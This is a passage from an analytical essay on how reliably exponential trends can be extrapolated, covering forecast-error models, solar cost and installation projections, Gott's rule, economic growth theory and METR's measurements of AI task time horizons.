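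Suppose the logarithm of a quantity rises by 0.10 a year on average, and a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.15 permanently shifts its level each year. A line fitted to 21 yearly values will typically have an R² of about 0.93, and the usual formula will give the growth rate a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The actual standard error is about 3.6 points, five times as large. If the logarithm rose by 0.35 a year with the same shocks, R² would exceed 0.99, but the estimate of the growth rate would be no more precise.

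The choice of starting year adds an error that R² does not measure. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. That is an average fall of 13.6% a year, but the average since 1980 is only about 10%. Over the next twenty years, the first rate would make solar modules 15 times cheaper and the second 7 times cheaper.

The error also depends on the choice of curve. Exponential and logistic curves can fit the same early data almost equally well, and a more flexible formula can fit the past better but predict worse. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) dropped a formula that used both time and the amount produced to explain falling costs from its comparison of forecasting methods. The formula fitted past costs well but made large and inconsistent errors on later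 ones.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond use a model in which shocks accumulate:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Someone who forecasts from a trend line expects a cost above the line to return to it. In a random walk, the cost does not tend to return to a line, so the forecast starts from the latest cost.

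The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes. The intermediate prices cancel, so the average depends only on the first and last prices.

A forecast for τ years ahead then has two sources of error. The future shocks add up to a variance of σ²τ. The estimated drift has a variance of σ²/m, and because the forecaster applies it τ times, it contributes σ²τ²/m. The expected squared error in the logarithm is the sum of the two:

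σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The table uses σ = 0.15, the value Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar modules, and m = 20. The last column gives the 95% prediction interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the future value if the model is right. A factor of 3 means the interval runs from a third of the forecast to three times it.

| Years ahead (τ) | From future shocks (τ) | From the estimated drift (τ²/m) | 95% range, either way |
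|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | Factor of 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | Factor of 3.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | Factor of 6.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | Factor of 13 |

When a forecast covers a longer period than the historical record, uncertainty about the growth rate adds more to the error than future shocks do. After thirty years, the top of the forecast range is about 160 times the bottom.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they are based on the assumption that the shocks are independent. Farmer and Lafond found that one unusually large fall in cost tends to follow another. Allowing for this widens the range to a factor of 4.6 after ten years and 32 after thirty.

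They tested the model by forecasting from many past dates, using only the five yearly changes before each date. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead, and compared them with the actual costs. The errors grew with the horizon much as the adjusted formula predicts. They had set the size of the adjustment to match these errors, so the overall match is weaker evidence for the formula than the fact that a single value worked across all twenty horizons.

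They also found that using more past data, up to sixteen yearly changes, reduced the errors by about as much as one would expect if each technology improved at a constant rate. This supports extrapolating steady exponential growth and gives no support to acceleration in the strict sense, at least over periods this short. Studies of computers over longer periods do find that the rate of improvement has risen.

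### Uncertain levels and firmer dates

A tenfold error in the forecast level moves the date when a quantity reaches a given level by 3.3 doubling times, as does a tenfold error in a ceiling. That is 50 years if the quantity doubles every 15 years, but only 13 months if it doubles every four months, as some recent measures of AI capability have done. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure how high a fast-growing quantity will be in ten years and still know fairly well when it will pass a given level, provided the trend continues.

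However, Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less regularly. The next table applies the simple formula to their estimates for five technologies, again with m = 20, over a ten-year horizon. The last column converts the error in the level into years at each technology's average rate of improvement.

| Technology | Cost halves every | Size of yearly shocks (σ) | 95% range for cost, either way | Equivalent error in the date |
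|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polystyrene | 12 years | 0.09 | Factor of 2.0 | 11 years |
| Solar modules | 6.9 years | 0.15 | Factor of 3.1 | 11 years |
| Memory chips | 1.5 years | 0.38 | Factor of 18 | 6 years |
| Transistors | 1.4 years | 0.24 | Factor of 6.2 | 4 years |
| DNA sequencing | 10 months | 0.83 | Factor of about 550 | 8 years |

The cost of DNA sequencing is almost unpredictable after ten years. The error in the predicted date is eight years, which is smaller than for polystyrene but still large for a ten-year forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's fit to all 53 technologies, the error in the date falls only from about seven years to six as the rate of improvement rises from 10% to 50% a year.

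A fast trend is easier to forecast mainly because it reaches any given level sooner, so errors have less time to accumulate. By the same formula, transistors become a thousand times cheaper in about 14 years, give or take 4 or 5, while solar modules take about 69 years, give or take 51. The whole range for transistors falls within twenty years, so a forecast based on them could satisfy premise 4.

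### How extrapolation has performed

Nagy and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They tested several formulas by fitting them to the data from before a given year and forecasting later costs. The two most successful were a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Wright's law did slightly better, especially over long horizons.

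The square root of the logarithmic error rose steadily, by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew faster than in proportion to time. As an example, the study used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels. The forecast was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11. Ten more years widened the range from a factor of about two in either direction to about five. These ranges show the typical error, so a 95% range would be wider.

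Moore's and Wright's laws must give the same forecast when production grows exponentially, as it did for nearly all 62 technologies, so their agreement is little reason to trust the forecast. Exponential growth makes total production double at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law gives a large error, the other usually gives an error of similar size in the same direction.

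Both laws also did better than experts in the comparison by Meng and colleagues. The comparison covered six technologies, listed in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024): nuclear power, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar modules and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that makes hydrogen from water. The models' ranges contained the costs observed in 2019 more often than the experts' ranges did. The experts again gave narrower ranges for 2030, although their record gives little reason for greater confidence. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier reviews of expert forecasts also found overconfidence.

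The trend methods had no consistent direction of bias. In that comparison they underestimated progress, and Meng and colleagues suggest this was because government policies and market forces had changed the energy sector. In Farmer and Lafond's larger sample, they slightly overestimated progress over long horizons.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental advisory body, publishes a yearly energy outlook that governments and companies use for planning. Its outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). The world actually added 50 gigawatts. Unearthed belongs to the campaign group Greenpeace, but independent researchers have found the same pattern.

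Jonathan Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains how the error kept recurring. The IEA's main scenario held yearly solar installations roughly constant at their latest level. When installations grew, the next outlook held them roughly constant at the new, higher level. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the 2018 outlook even projected a steady decline in installations until 2035.

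The IEA replied that these scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts, which is the distinction demographers draw between projections and forecasts. But Koomey points out that the scenarios were also inconsistent. The cost of solar panels falls by 20–25% each time total production doubles, so two more decades of constant sales would have made panels much cheaper, yet sales in the scenarios didn't rise in response. He suspects that the IEA treated policy as almost the only reason people install solar panels.

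Like the IEA, most models of energy and the economy have underestimated the growth of renewables, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. The IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, though, according to researchers at LUT University in Finland, who checked its outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and wrote about them in pv magazine. Assuming little change works well for total demand, which changes slowly, but very poorly for solar power. By 2022, the IEA expected 76% more growth in renewables than it had two years before, as Gabbatiss (2022) found in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. But even the scenario in that year's outlook in which the world reaches net-zero emissions had yearly solar installations peaking at 657 gigawatts in 2040. The world installed 664 gigawatts in 2025, according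 to industry figures in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*.

Farmer and Lafond tried the opposite approach in an appendix to their paper. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013 and supplied 0.22% of the world's energy, while total energy use had grown by 2.6% a year. If both trends continued, solar would supply 20% of all energy in 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels would generate 16% of electricity in 2050.

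The outcome so far lies between the two projections. In 2025 solar power met about 9% of the world's electricity demand, already more than halfway to the IEA's figure for 2050. Farmer and Lafond estimate that electricity generation uses about 40% of the world's energy, so solar supplied roughly 4% of all energy. Their extrapolation implied 11% for 2025, which was about three times too high after twelve years. It was only three or four years early, though, because it had solar reaching 4% in about 2022.

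Solar growth has since slowed sharply. Yearly installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Early in 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast that the world would install 753 gigawatts in 2026. It cut this to 649 gigawatts in December 2025 and to 584 the following October, which would be an 11% fall from 2025, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026) reports that another research firm, GlobalData, blames most of the decline on China's move to market-based electricity prices.

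Adding 584 gigawatts to the 3,000 already installed still increases total capacity by about 19%. But capacity had tripled in the previous four years, growing 32% a year. A forecaster who assumed in 2022 that the growth rate would hold would now have to predict a later date.

Slower growth also makes dates harder to predict. The industry association SolarPower Europe expects yearly solar installations to reach 864 gigawatts in 2030, while BloombergNEF expects them to reach that level in 2035, according to its December forecast in pv magazine's *BNEF flags potential global solar slowdown in 2026 as China cools* (2025).

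### Which technologies get tested

These backtests may make extrapolation look better than it is, because researchers can test it only on technologies that left a record. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, but required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, so they could not include technologies that failed after three years.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. These included nuclear power, whose costs had risen, as well as crude oil, petrol and Brazilian ethanol. The choice made sense for a study of technologies that improve, but it relied on the complete record. A forecaster in the middle of the record would not have known which technologies to leave out.

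Of the remaining 53 technologies, 39 were chemicals or metals, and many of their price series stop around 1972 because they come from a book published that year. The oil price jumped in 1973 and raised the cost of making many chemicals. Farmer and Lafond note that the forecast errors they measured include the effects of any breaks in the trends they studied, but the sample contains little evidence of how forecasts for those chemicals would have fared after 1973.

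Predictions about which technologies will matter have a worse record. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked in advance and judged the forecasts poor. Picking a breakthrough is harder than extending a known cost curve, but anyone who predicts a transformation from a young technology has to do both.

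Choosing the most impressive trend also exaggerates its growth rate. Suppose fifty quantities all have a true average growth rate of 10% a year, with random shocks as large as those for solar modules, and a writer picks the one that grew fastest over the past twenty years. Its measured growth will typically be about 17.5% a year, because favorable shocks helped make it the fastest. If the writer extends that rate for another twenty years, the forecast will be about 4.5 times too high on average, even though the true rate has not changed.

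### Gott's rule

All the calculations above assume that the trend continues. Some forecasters estimate how long a trend will last from its age alone. One such rule is the version of Lindy's law given earlier, under which a trend has an even chance of doubling its present age. It is also called Gott's rule, after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott.

Gott (1993) based the rule on the Copernican principle, which holds that an observer is probably not in a special place, and applied it to time. If you come across something at a random point in its life, there is a 95% chance that between 1/40 and 39/40 of its life has passed. Its future is 39 times as long as its past if 1/40 has passed, and 1/39 as long if 39/40 has passed.

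Gott had used the same reasoning when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it went up. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later. He also tested the 95% range on 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared. In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a success rate of 94.55%, with one case still undecided.

The rule succeeds partly because its ranges are so wide. In New Scientist, Gott describes how three mathematicians applied it in 1993 to Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years. They predicted that it would last between 4.3 months and 546 years longer. The government lost power three and a half years later.

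The main objection comes from physicist Carlton Caves's *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He agrees that in a large sample chosen without regard to age, about half of the members will be in the first half of their lives. But that does not give each member a 50% chance of doubling its age. Once you know something's age, the forecast depends on what you already knew about how long such things last. The test on world leaders confirms only the statement about the whole sample.

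Caves illustrated this with his colleagues' dogs. In 1999 he found six that were more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. He gave Gott odds of two to one, so under the rule Gott could expect to win $3,000 in total. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the full list of 24. By mid-2008 all six had died without doubling their ages.

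The rule does give valid predictions if the chance of something lasting at least T years is proportional to 1/T. The chance of reaching age t + s after reaching age t is then t / (t + s), which matches the rule. Caves shows that making this assumption amounts to knowing no relevant time scale. The rule fails for dogs because we know their normal lifespan, which is such a time scale.

Growth trends often have an identifiable time scale too. Suppose a technology's share of world spending has doubled every two years for twenty years and has now reached 1%. Gott's rule gives the trend a 50% chance of lasting another twenty years. But the technology would take up all world spending after 6.6 more doublings, or about 13 years, so the real chance is zero. The rule is a reasonable last resort for a forecaster who knows nothing about what sustains a trend or what could stop it, but its 95% range for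 a twenty-year-old trend runs from another six months to another 780 years.

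## Whether continued growth would bring a transformation

Premise 5, that reaching the forecaster's chosen level brings a transformation, could be false even if the curve continues as predicted and reaches that level within twenty years. At the rate Hilbert and López measured, the world's storage capacity would grow 63-fold in twenty years, but the forecaster would have to explain what people could do with the extra storage that would remake the economy.

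Forecasters can support premise 5 with a threshold claim, that something new becomes possible at a certain level, as when a machine gets good enough to do a job without a person. They can also use a feedback claim, that the growing quantity speeds up its own growth, as when better computers help engineers design computers. Many forecasts include neither and rely on the size of the projected number.

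Computing is a good test of whether enormous growth in a technology is enough to transform the economy. William Nordhaus (2017) estimates in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that computing is now millions of billions of times faster and cheaper than the quickest human calculators of the nineteenth century. Yet American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and has been much slower since 1970. Around 1900, mechanical calculators began to replace "lightning calculators", people prized for adding long columns of figures quickly. That job disappeared, but it was far too small a part of the economy for its loss to change the overall growth rate.

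A forecaster who makes a threshold claim also has to say where the threshold is. A popular choice is the computing speed of the human brain. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) cites estimates of this speed from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. Supercomputers were getting 82% faster each year when Nordhaus wrote, and even at that pace they would need 44 years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest. They passed Nordhaus's figure of 10¹⁸ in 2022, with no visible effect on economic growth.

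### More science, but the same growth rate

The twentieth century provides the main historical evidence against premise 5. At the rates Bornmann and colleagues found, the total number of scientific publications grew about 74-fold between 1900 and 2000. Income per head in the leading economies grew by roughly 2% a year, or about sevenfold over the century. If the growth rate of income had risen in proportion to the total number of publications, it would have reached almost 150% a year by 2000, but it barely changed. Growth of 2% a year transforms daily life over a century, but raises income by only 49% in twenty years.

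Charles Jones's 1995 theory, in which ideas get harder to find, explains how research could expand so much without speeding up growth. In a simple version, technology A improves according to

dA/dt = δLA^φ

where L is research effort, δ is a positive constant, and φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects the search for more. If φ = 1, as in some earlier theories, the percentage growth rate is δL, so twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. The twentieth century contradicts this. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more work than the last. When research effort grows at a rate n, technology settles at a growth rate of n / (1 − φ). With φ = −1 and effort growing by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year for as long as the effort keeps growing.

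In Jones's account, exponential growth in the number of researchers keeps economic growth steady. If the number of researchers kept growing at the same rate for another twenty years, economic growth would stay steady too. Faster economic growth would require research effort to grow faster than before.

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet made the stronger claim that scientific progress is linear despite exponential growth in resources, and that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but he supported it with a simulation. In it, a field contains 100 possible discoveries of random importance and difficulty, and each researcher in turn makes the most valuable discoveries that a fixed amount of effort allows. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points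 of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

The drops in Chollet's simulation are 61% and then 21%. He called this an exponential decline, which exponentially growing effort would turn into linear progress, but an exponential decline has the same percentage drop at every step. The figures closely match a rule in which total impact grows with the square root of total effort, which is Jones's equation with φ = −1. Under this rule, if effort grows exponentially, knowledge also grows exponentially at half the rate of effort, at least until most of the field's discoveries have been made. The simulation therefore supports Jones's equation better than it supports linear progress.

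### The slowest essential task

If computers take over 90% of the work in making something and do it instantly, but people still need as long as before for the other 10%, output per person can rise at most tenfold, however much the computers improve.

Economists express this through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch from one input to another as relative costs change. If it is above 1, the input that is getting cheaper takes a growing share of total costs, while if it is below 1, the scarce input takes a growing share and eventually limits how fast output can grow. Suppose output initially depends equally on computing and labour, and computing then grows a million-fold while labour stays the same. Output doubles if the elasticity is 0.5, grows a thousandfold if it is 1, and grows about 250,000-fold if it is 2.

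A similar effect operates through consumers, who may spend less of their income on whatever becomes cheap. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to shrink slightly as a share of spending. This slowed the growth of total consumption, but only by about 0.1% a year.

The limiting task caps output, but the cap can be high. A tenfold rise over twenty years would be growth of 12% a year, which would easily count as a transformation. If people still had to do half of the work, output could only double, and growth over the same period would be 3.5% a year. The argument against a transformation therefore depends on showing that a large part of the work will remain human.

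The last tasks to be automated also matter more than the first. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft with two pilots. Replacing one doubles the output per pilot, but replacing both means that the supply of pilots no longer limits flying. However, he also describes work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which innovation keeps creating new tasks that people do better than machines, so there may be new tasks for people by the time machines have mastered today's.

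### Good's argument and automated research

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument combines a threshold with feedback and does not depend on a historical growth curve, so a forecaster can accept it while rejecting every historical extrapolation.

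But being able to design a better machine is not enough for an explosion. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter and so on, the total gain never exceeds two units. Chollet expects something like this because he thinks there is a limited amount to discover about intelligence, though he accepts that progress could look exponential at first.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applied the idea of feedback to the whole economy. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, or doubling every 2.6 years, and asked whether it could happen by 2100. In his account, growth sped up over the past 10,000 years because labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose. This feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children. As in Alexander's argument, AI systems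 that could do people's work, including research, would restore it.

This is a good answer to the evidence from the twentieth century. Research effort grew then because countries trained more people, and no economy could manufacture researchers. Steady growth under those conditions is weak evidence about how an economy that could manufacture them would grow.

It also largely answers the objection that ideas get harder to find. If machines do all the work of both production and research, they can build more machines, so research effort grows exponentially even if technology stands still. Jones's equation then implies that technology grows exponentially too. Better technology lets the machines multiply faster, which raises the growth rate of research effort and, in turn, of technology. In this simple model, growth accelerates even with φ = −1, until the machines run short of something they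 cannot make.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which data bring diminishing returns but never wear out, while machines wear out but can be replaced using output. In the model, data and machines together make output infinite in finite time, and without capital accumulation there is no lasting growth. The model does not need Nordhaus's assumption that capital readily replaces labour.

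These models calculate the consequences of automation but give little guidance on when it will happen. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that automation follows a logistic curve, and acknowledges that this makes the largest real-world uncertainty an input to the model. Davidson's question also allowed 79 years, about four times the period that counts as near-term.

### Growth that cannot last ten thousand years

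Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that even ordinary growth is unsustainable. At 2% a year, the world economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be roughly 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size (1.02^8200). Karnofsky estimates that our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and no one could leave it in that time, even at the speed of light. Each atom in the galaxy would therefore have to support at least three economies as large as today's.

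Faster growth would reach the limit sooner. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years. The physical limits on energy are closer still. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, continued growth in energy use would heat the Earth's surface enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source.

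Karnofsky grants that people could conceivably find ways to get far more value from each atom, but argues that this would itself require a more radical change than any in history so far.

Karnofsky concludes that the present is an unusual period, which could end in three ways. Growth could fade away (stagnation), speed up until it hit the limits (explosion), or end in a catastrophe (collapse). The arithmetic is equally compatible with all three. He argues for an explosion from the past acceleration of world output and Roodman's curve, so the problems with ancient data described earlier also apply to that part of his case.

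The arithmetic also gives little support to a near-term forecast. If growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 8,200 years, the chance of it ending in the next twenty would be about 0.24%. Some readers told Karnofsky that something a few thousand years away doesn't matter yet. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he replies that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would. A few thousand years is short on that scale, but the scale is too coarse for a forecaster who needs a date within twenty years.

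### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus worked out what an economy should look like as it approaches explosive growth. In his main example, the amount of labour is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (such as computers and software) is 1.25. After about 70 years, the growth rate exceeds the range of his chart. Wages also rise rapidly, although labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth accelerates in this example even though the rate of innovation is constant. Growth accelerates because capital produces more capital and accounts for a growing share of production.

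He derived six tests from this analysis and applied them to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the tests and updates them monthly.

| Sign of approaching explosive growth | Nordhaus's result | Stanford reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped: hard to estimate regularly |
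| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped: the ratio could fall instead |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | Mild evidence on two measures, strong on one |
| Fast productivity growth that statistics miss | Negative | Dropped: no regular data |

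Nordhaus used the two positive results to estimate how far away the singularity might be. Capital's share of income had risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and in his model growth exceeds 20% a year when the share is about that high. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He concluded from these estimates that the singularity was not near.

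His negative results are more convincing than his dates, which are themselves extrapolations. He extended past trends at their old pace, but the process speeds up in his model. The capital share is also an unreliable sign, because much of its rise may come from housing and companies charging higher prices relative to their costs. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* takes this objection seriously.

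The Stanford researchers use five indicators for the three tests they kept and have added seven others, including interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, six of the twelve were neutral, four showed mild evidence of a transformation and two showed strong evidence. In May, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) listed seven as neutral, three as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

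Its scoring method explains part of the pattern. The researchers simulate how each indicator might have moved by chance, and call the evidence mild if the actual value exceeds 80% of the simulated values and strong if it exceeds 95%. By chance alone, two or three of the twelve indicators would be expected to show at least mild evidence, and six do. But the simulations hold each indicator's trend flat after 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising as it did before can eventually count as strong evidence. Both strong indicators, the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing long upward trends, so they could have received that rating without accelerating.

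Productivity is the most direct of these measures, and economists disagree about its recent rise. According to Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent gains come mainly from falling working hours, whereas faster output growth led the 1990s acceleration from its first year. Even at 2.7% annual growth, output per hour would take 26 years to double.

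Nordhaus's tests are suited to detecting a gradual takeover by capital, in which warning signs appear decades ahead. Their results are weaker evidence against a forecast like Good's, because few such signs might appear until machines could do the last essential tasks.

### What a causal mechanism adds

Kendiukhov's model illustrates how a curve fitted to past progress can miss a later change in what drives that progress. In the model, human engineers double AI's performance every 18 months until it matches their own. AI then takes over the engineering, and its speed of improvement depends on its own ability. If AI starts at a hundredth of the human level, it takes ten years to catch up. If its speed of improvement is then proportional to the square of its ability, the formula reaches infinity 2.2 years later.

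Replacing the square with the power 1.1 lengthens that last stage to about 22 years. If the percentage growth rate depends only on the logarithm of ability, the formula never reaches infinity. All three versions follow the same curve for the first ten years, so even perfect data from that period could not show whether a transformation would come after 12 years, after 32, or never. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the present trend cannot answer this question, but suggests that feedback might begin to show before AI fully matches its engineers.

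Anyone who proposes a mechanism for a transformation can look for evidence of it directly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) defines a feedback elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when ability rises by 1%. To support a claim of singular growth, this elasticity has to stay above 1 during a period when memory, power and cooling do not limit progress. Analysts could estimate it long before any explosive growth, but a high value would not be enough, because progress also speeds up when companies spend more on research. Analysts therefore have to separate AI's contribution from that of spending, as studies of AI research have begun to do.

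Knowing the mechanism can also reveal earlier that a forecast is failing. Von Foerster had assumed that better living standards would make populations grow faster, so falling birth rates were evidence against his formula well before the world's population fell below its predictions.

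## Extrapolating the growth of AI capabilities

Forecasts that AI will soon transform the economy now rest mostly on measurements of what AI systems can do. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that plots the length of the tasks each new model can complete. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that this length will keep growing. Forecasters argue that if it keeps doubling every few months, AI systems will soon complete projects that take people months, including research to improve AI itself.

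### METR's time horizon

METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 (2019) and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), so METR combined three. One consists of 66 steps that each take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Another contains research problems on which most experts make progress when given eight hours.

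For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures human working time, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes. The researchers then plot the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

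The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two values imply a β of about 0.58, and the same curve gives 7 minutes at 90% success and 7 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is a long extrapolation, but it shows that a model with a long 50% horizon may be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks.

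In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Later readings, including the one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

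The doubling time shortens with a later starting date, as it would if growth were accelerating in the strict sense. But the estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations used mostly the same models. Measurements are also weakest for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

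The newest models are the hardest to place on the curve because they solve nearly all the test tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, models would need almost eleven months to go from the bottom of that range to the top. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

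### From sixteen hours to a working month

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates a time horizon of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the same model a time horizon of 4 hours at 80% success, which is 5.4 doublings short of a working month. The table shows how long 3.4 and 5.4 doublings would take at three doubling times.

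| From | To | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 167 hours | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 4 hours, 80% success | 167 hours | 16 months | 22 months | 35 months |
| 16 hours, 50% success | 2,000 hours (a working year) | 20 months | 28 months | 45 months |

Every entry is less than four years, so premise 4, that the data fix the date closely enough to call it near, easily holds here. The wait is more than twice as long at the slowest rate as at the fastest, but it is still short. Because the trend is so fast, an error in the level changes the date very little.

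The starting level is only a lower bound, because METR's tasks go up to about 16 hours and METR considers any measurement beyond that unreliable. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every date calculated from 16 hours would come one doubling time earlier, or between three and six and a half months.

Checking whether the forecast had come true would be expensive. Timing one person on each of twenty month-long tasks would cost about $500,000 at $150 an hour. Forecasters are therefore extending the curve into a range where nobody can yet measure it.

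### Why the same progress can look linear or exponential

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen at a nearly constant rate of about 15 points a year.

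The straight line on the index and METR's exponential describe roughly the same progress. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, fifteen points a year means three doublings, or one every four months.

Ord uses chess ratings to explain the problem. A chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their strength, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Neither scale is the correct one, so Premise 1, that the measure has grown by a regular law, can be true of the horizon without showing that "AI capability" is exponential in any deeper sense.

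The choice of scale does not change the date on which a model first completes a particular job, so people forecasting that date can ignore much of this problem. It matters more when forecasters infer from the shape of the curve that progress is about to explode. Epoch's trend line steepens once, in 2024, and METR's shorter recent doubling times fit a single speed-up as well as they fit continuing acceleration.

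### Whether test tasks stand for real work

Premise 2 requires the horizon to reflect how well AI can do the work it is supposed to transform. In 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that how long a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Lee points out that the tasks used to measure the horizon are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check. In real workplaces, tasks depend on one another and on other people, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

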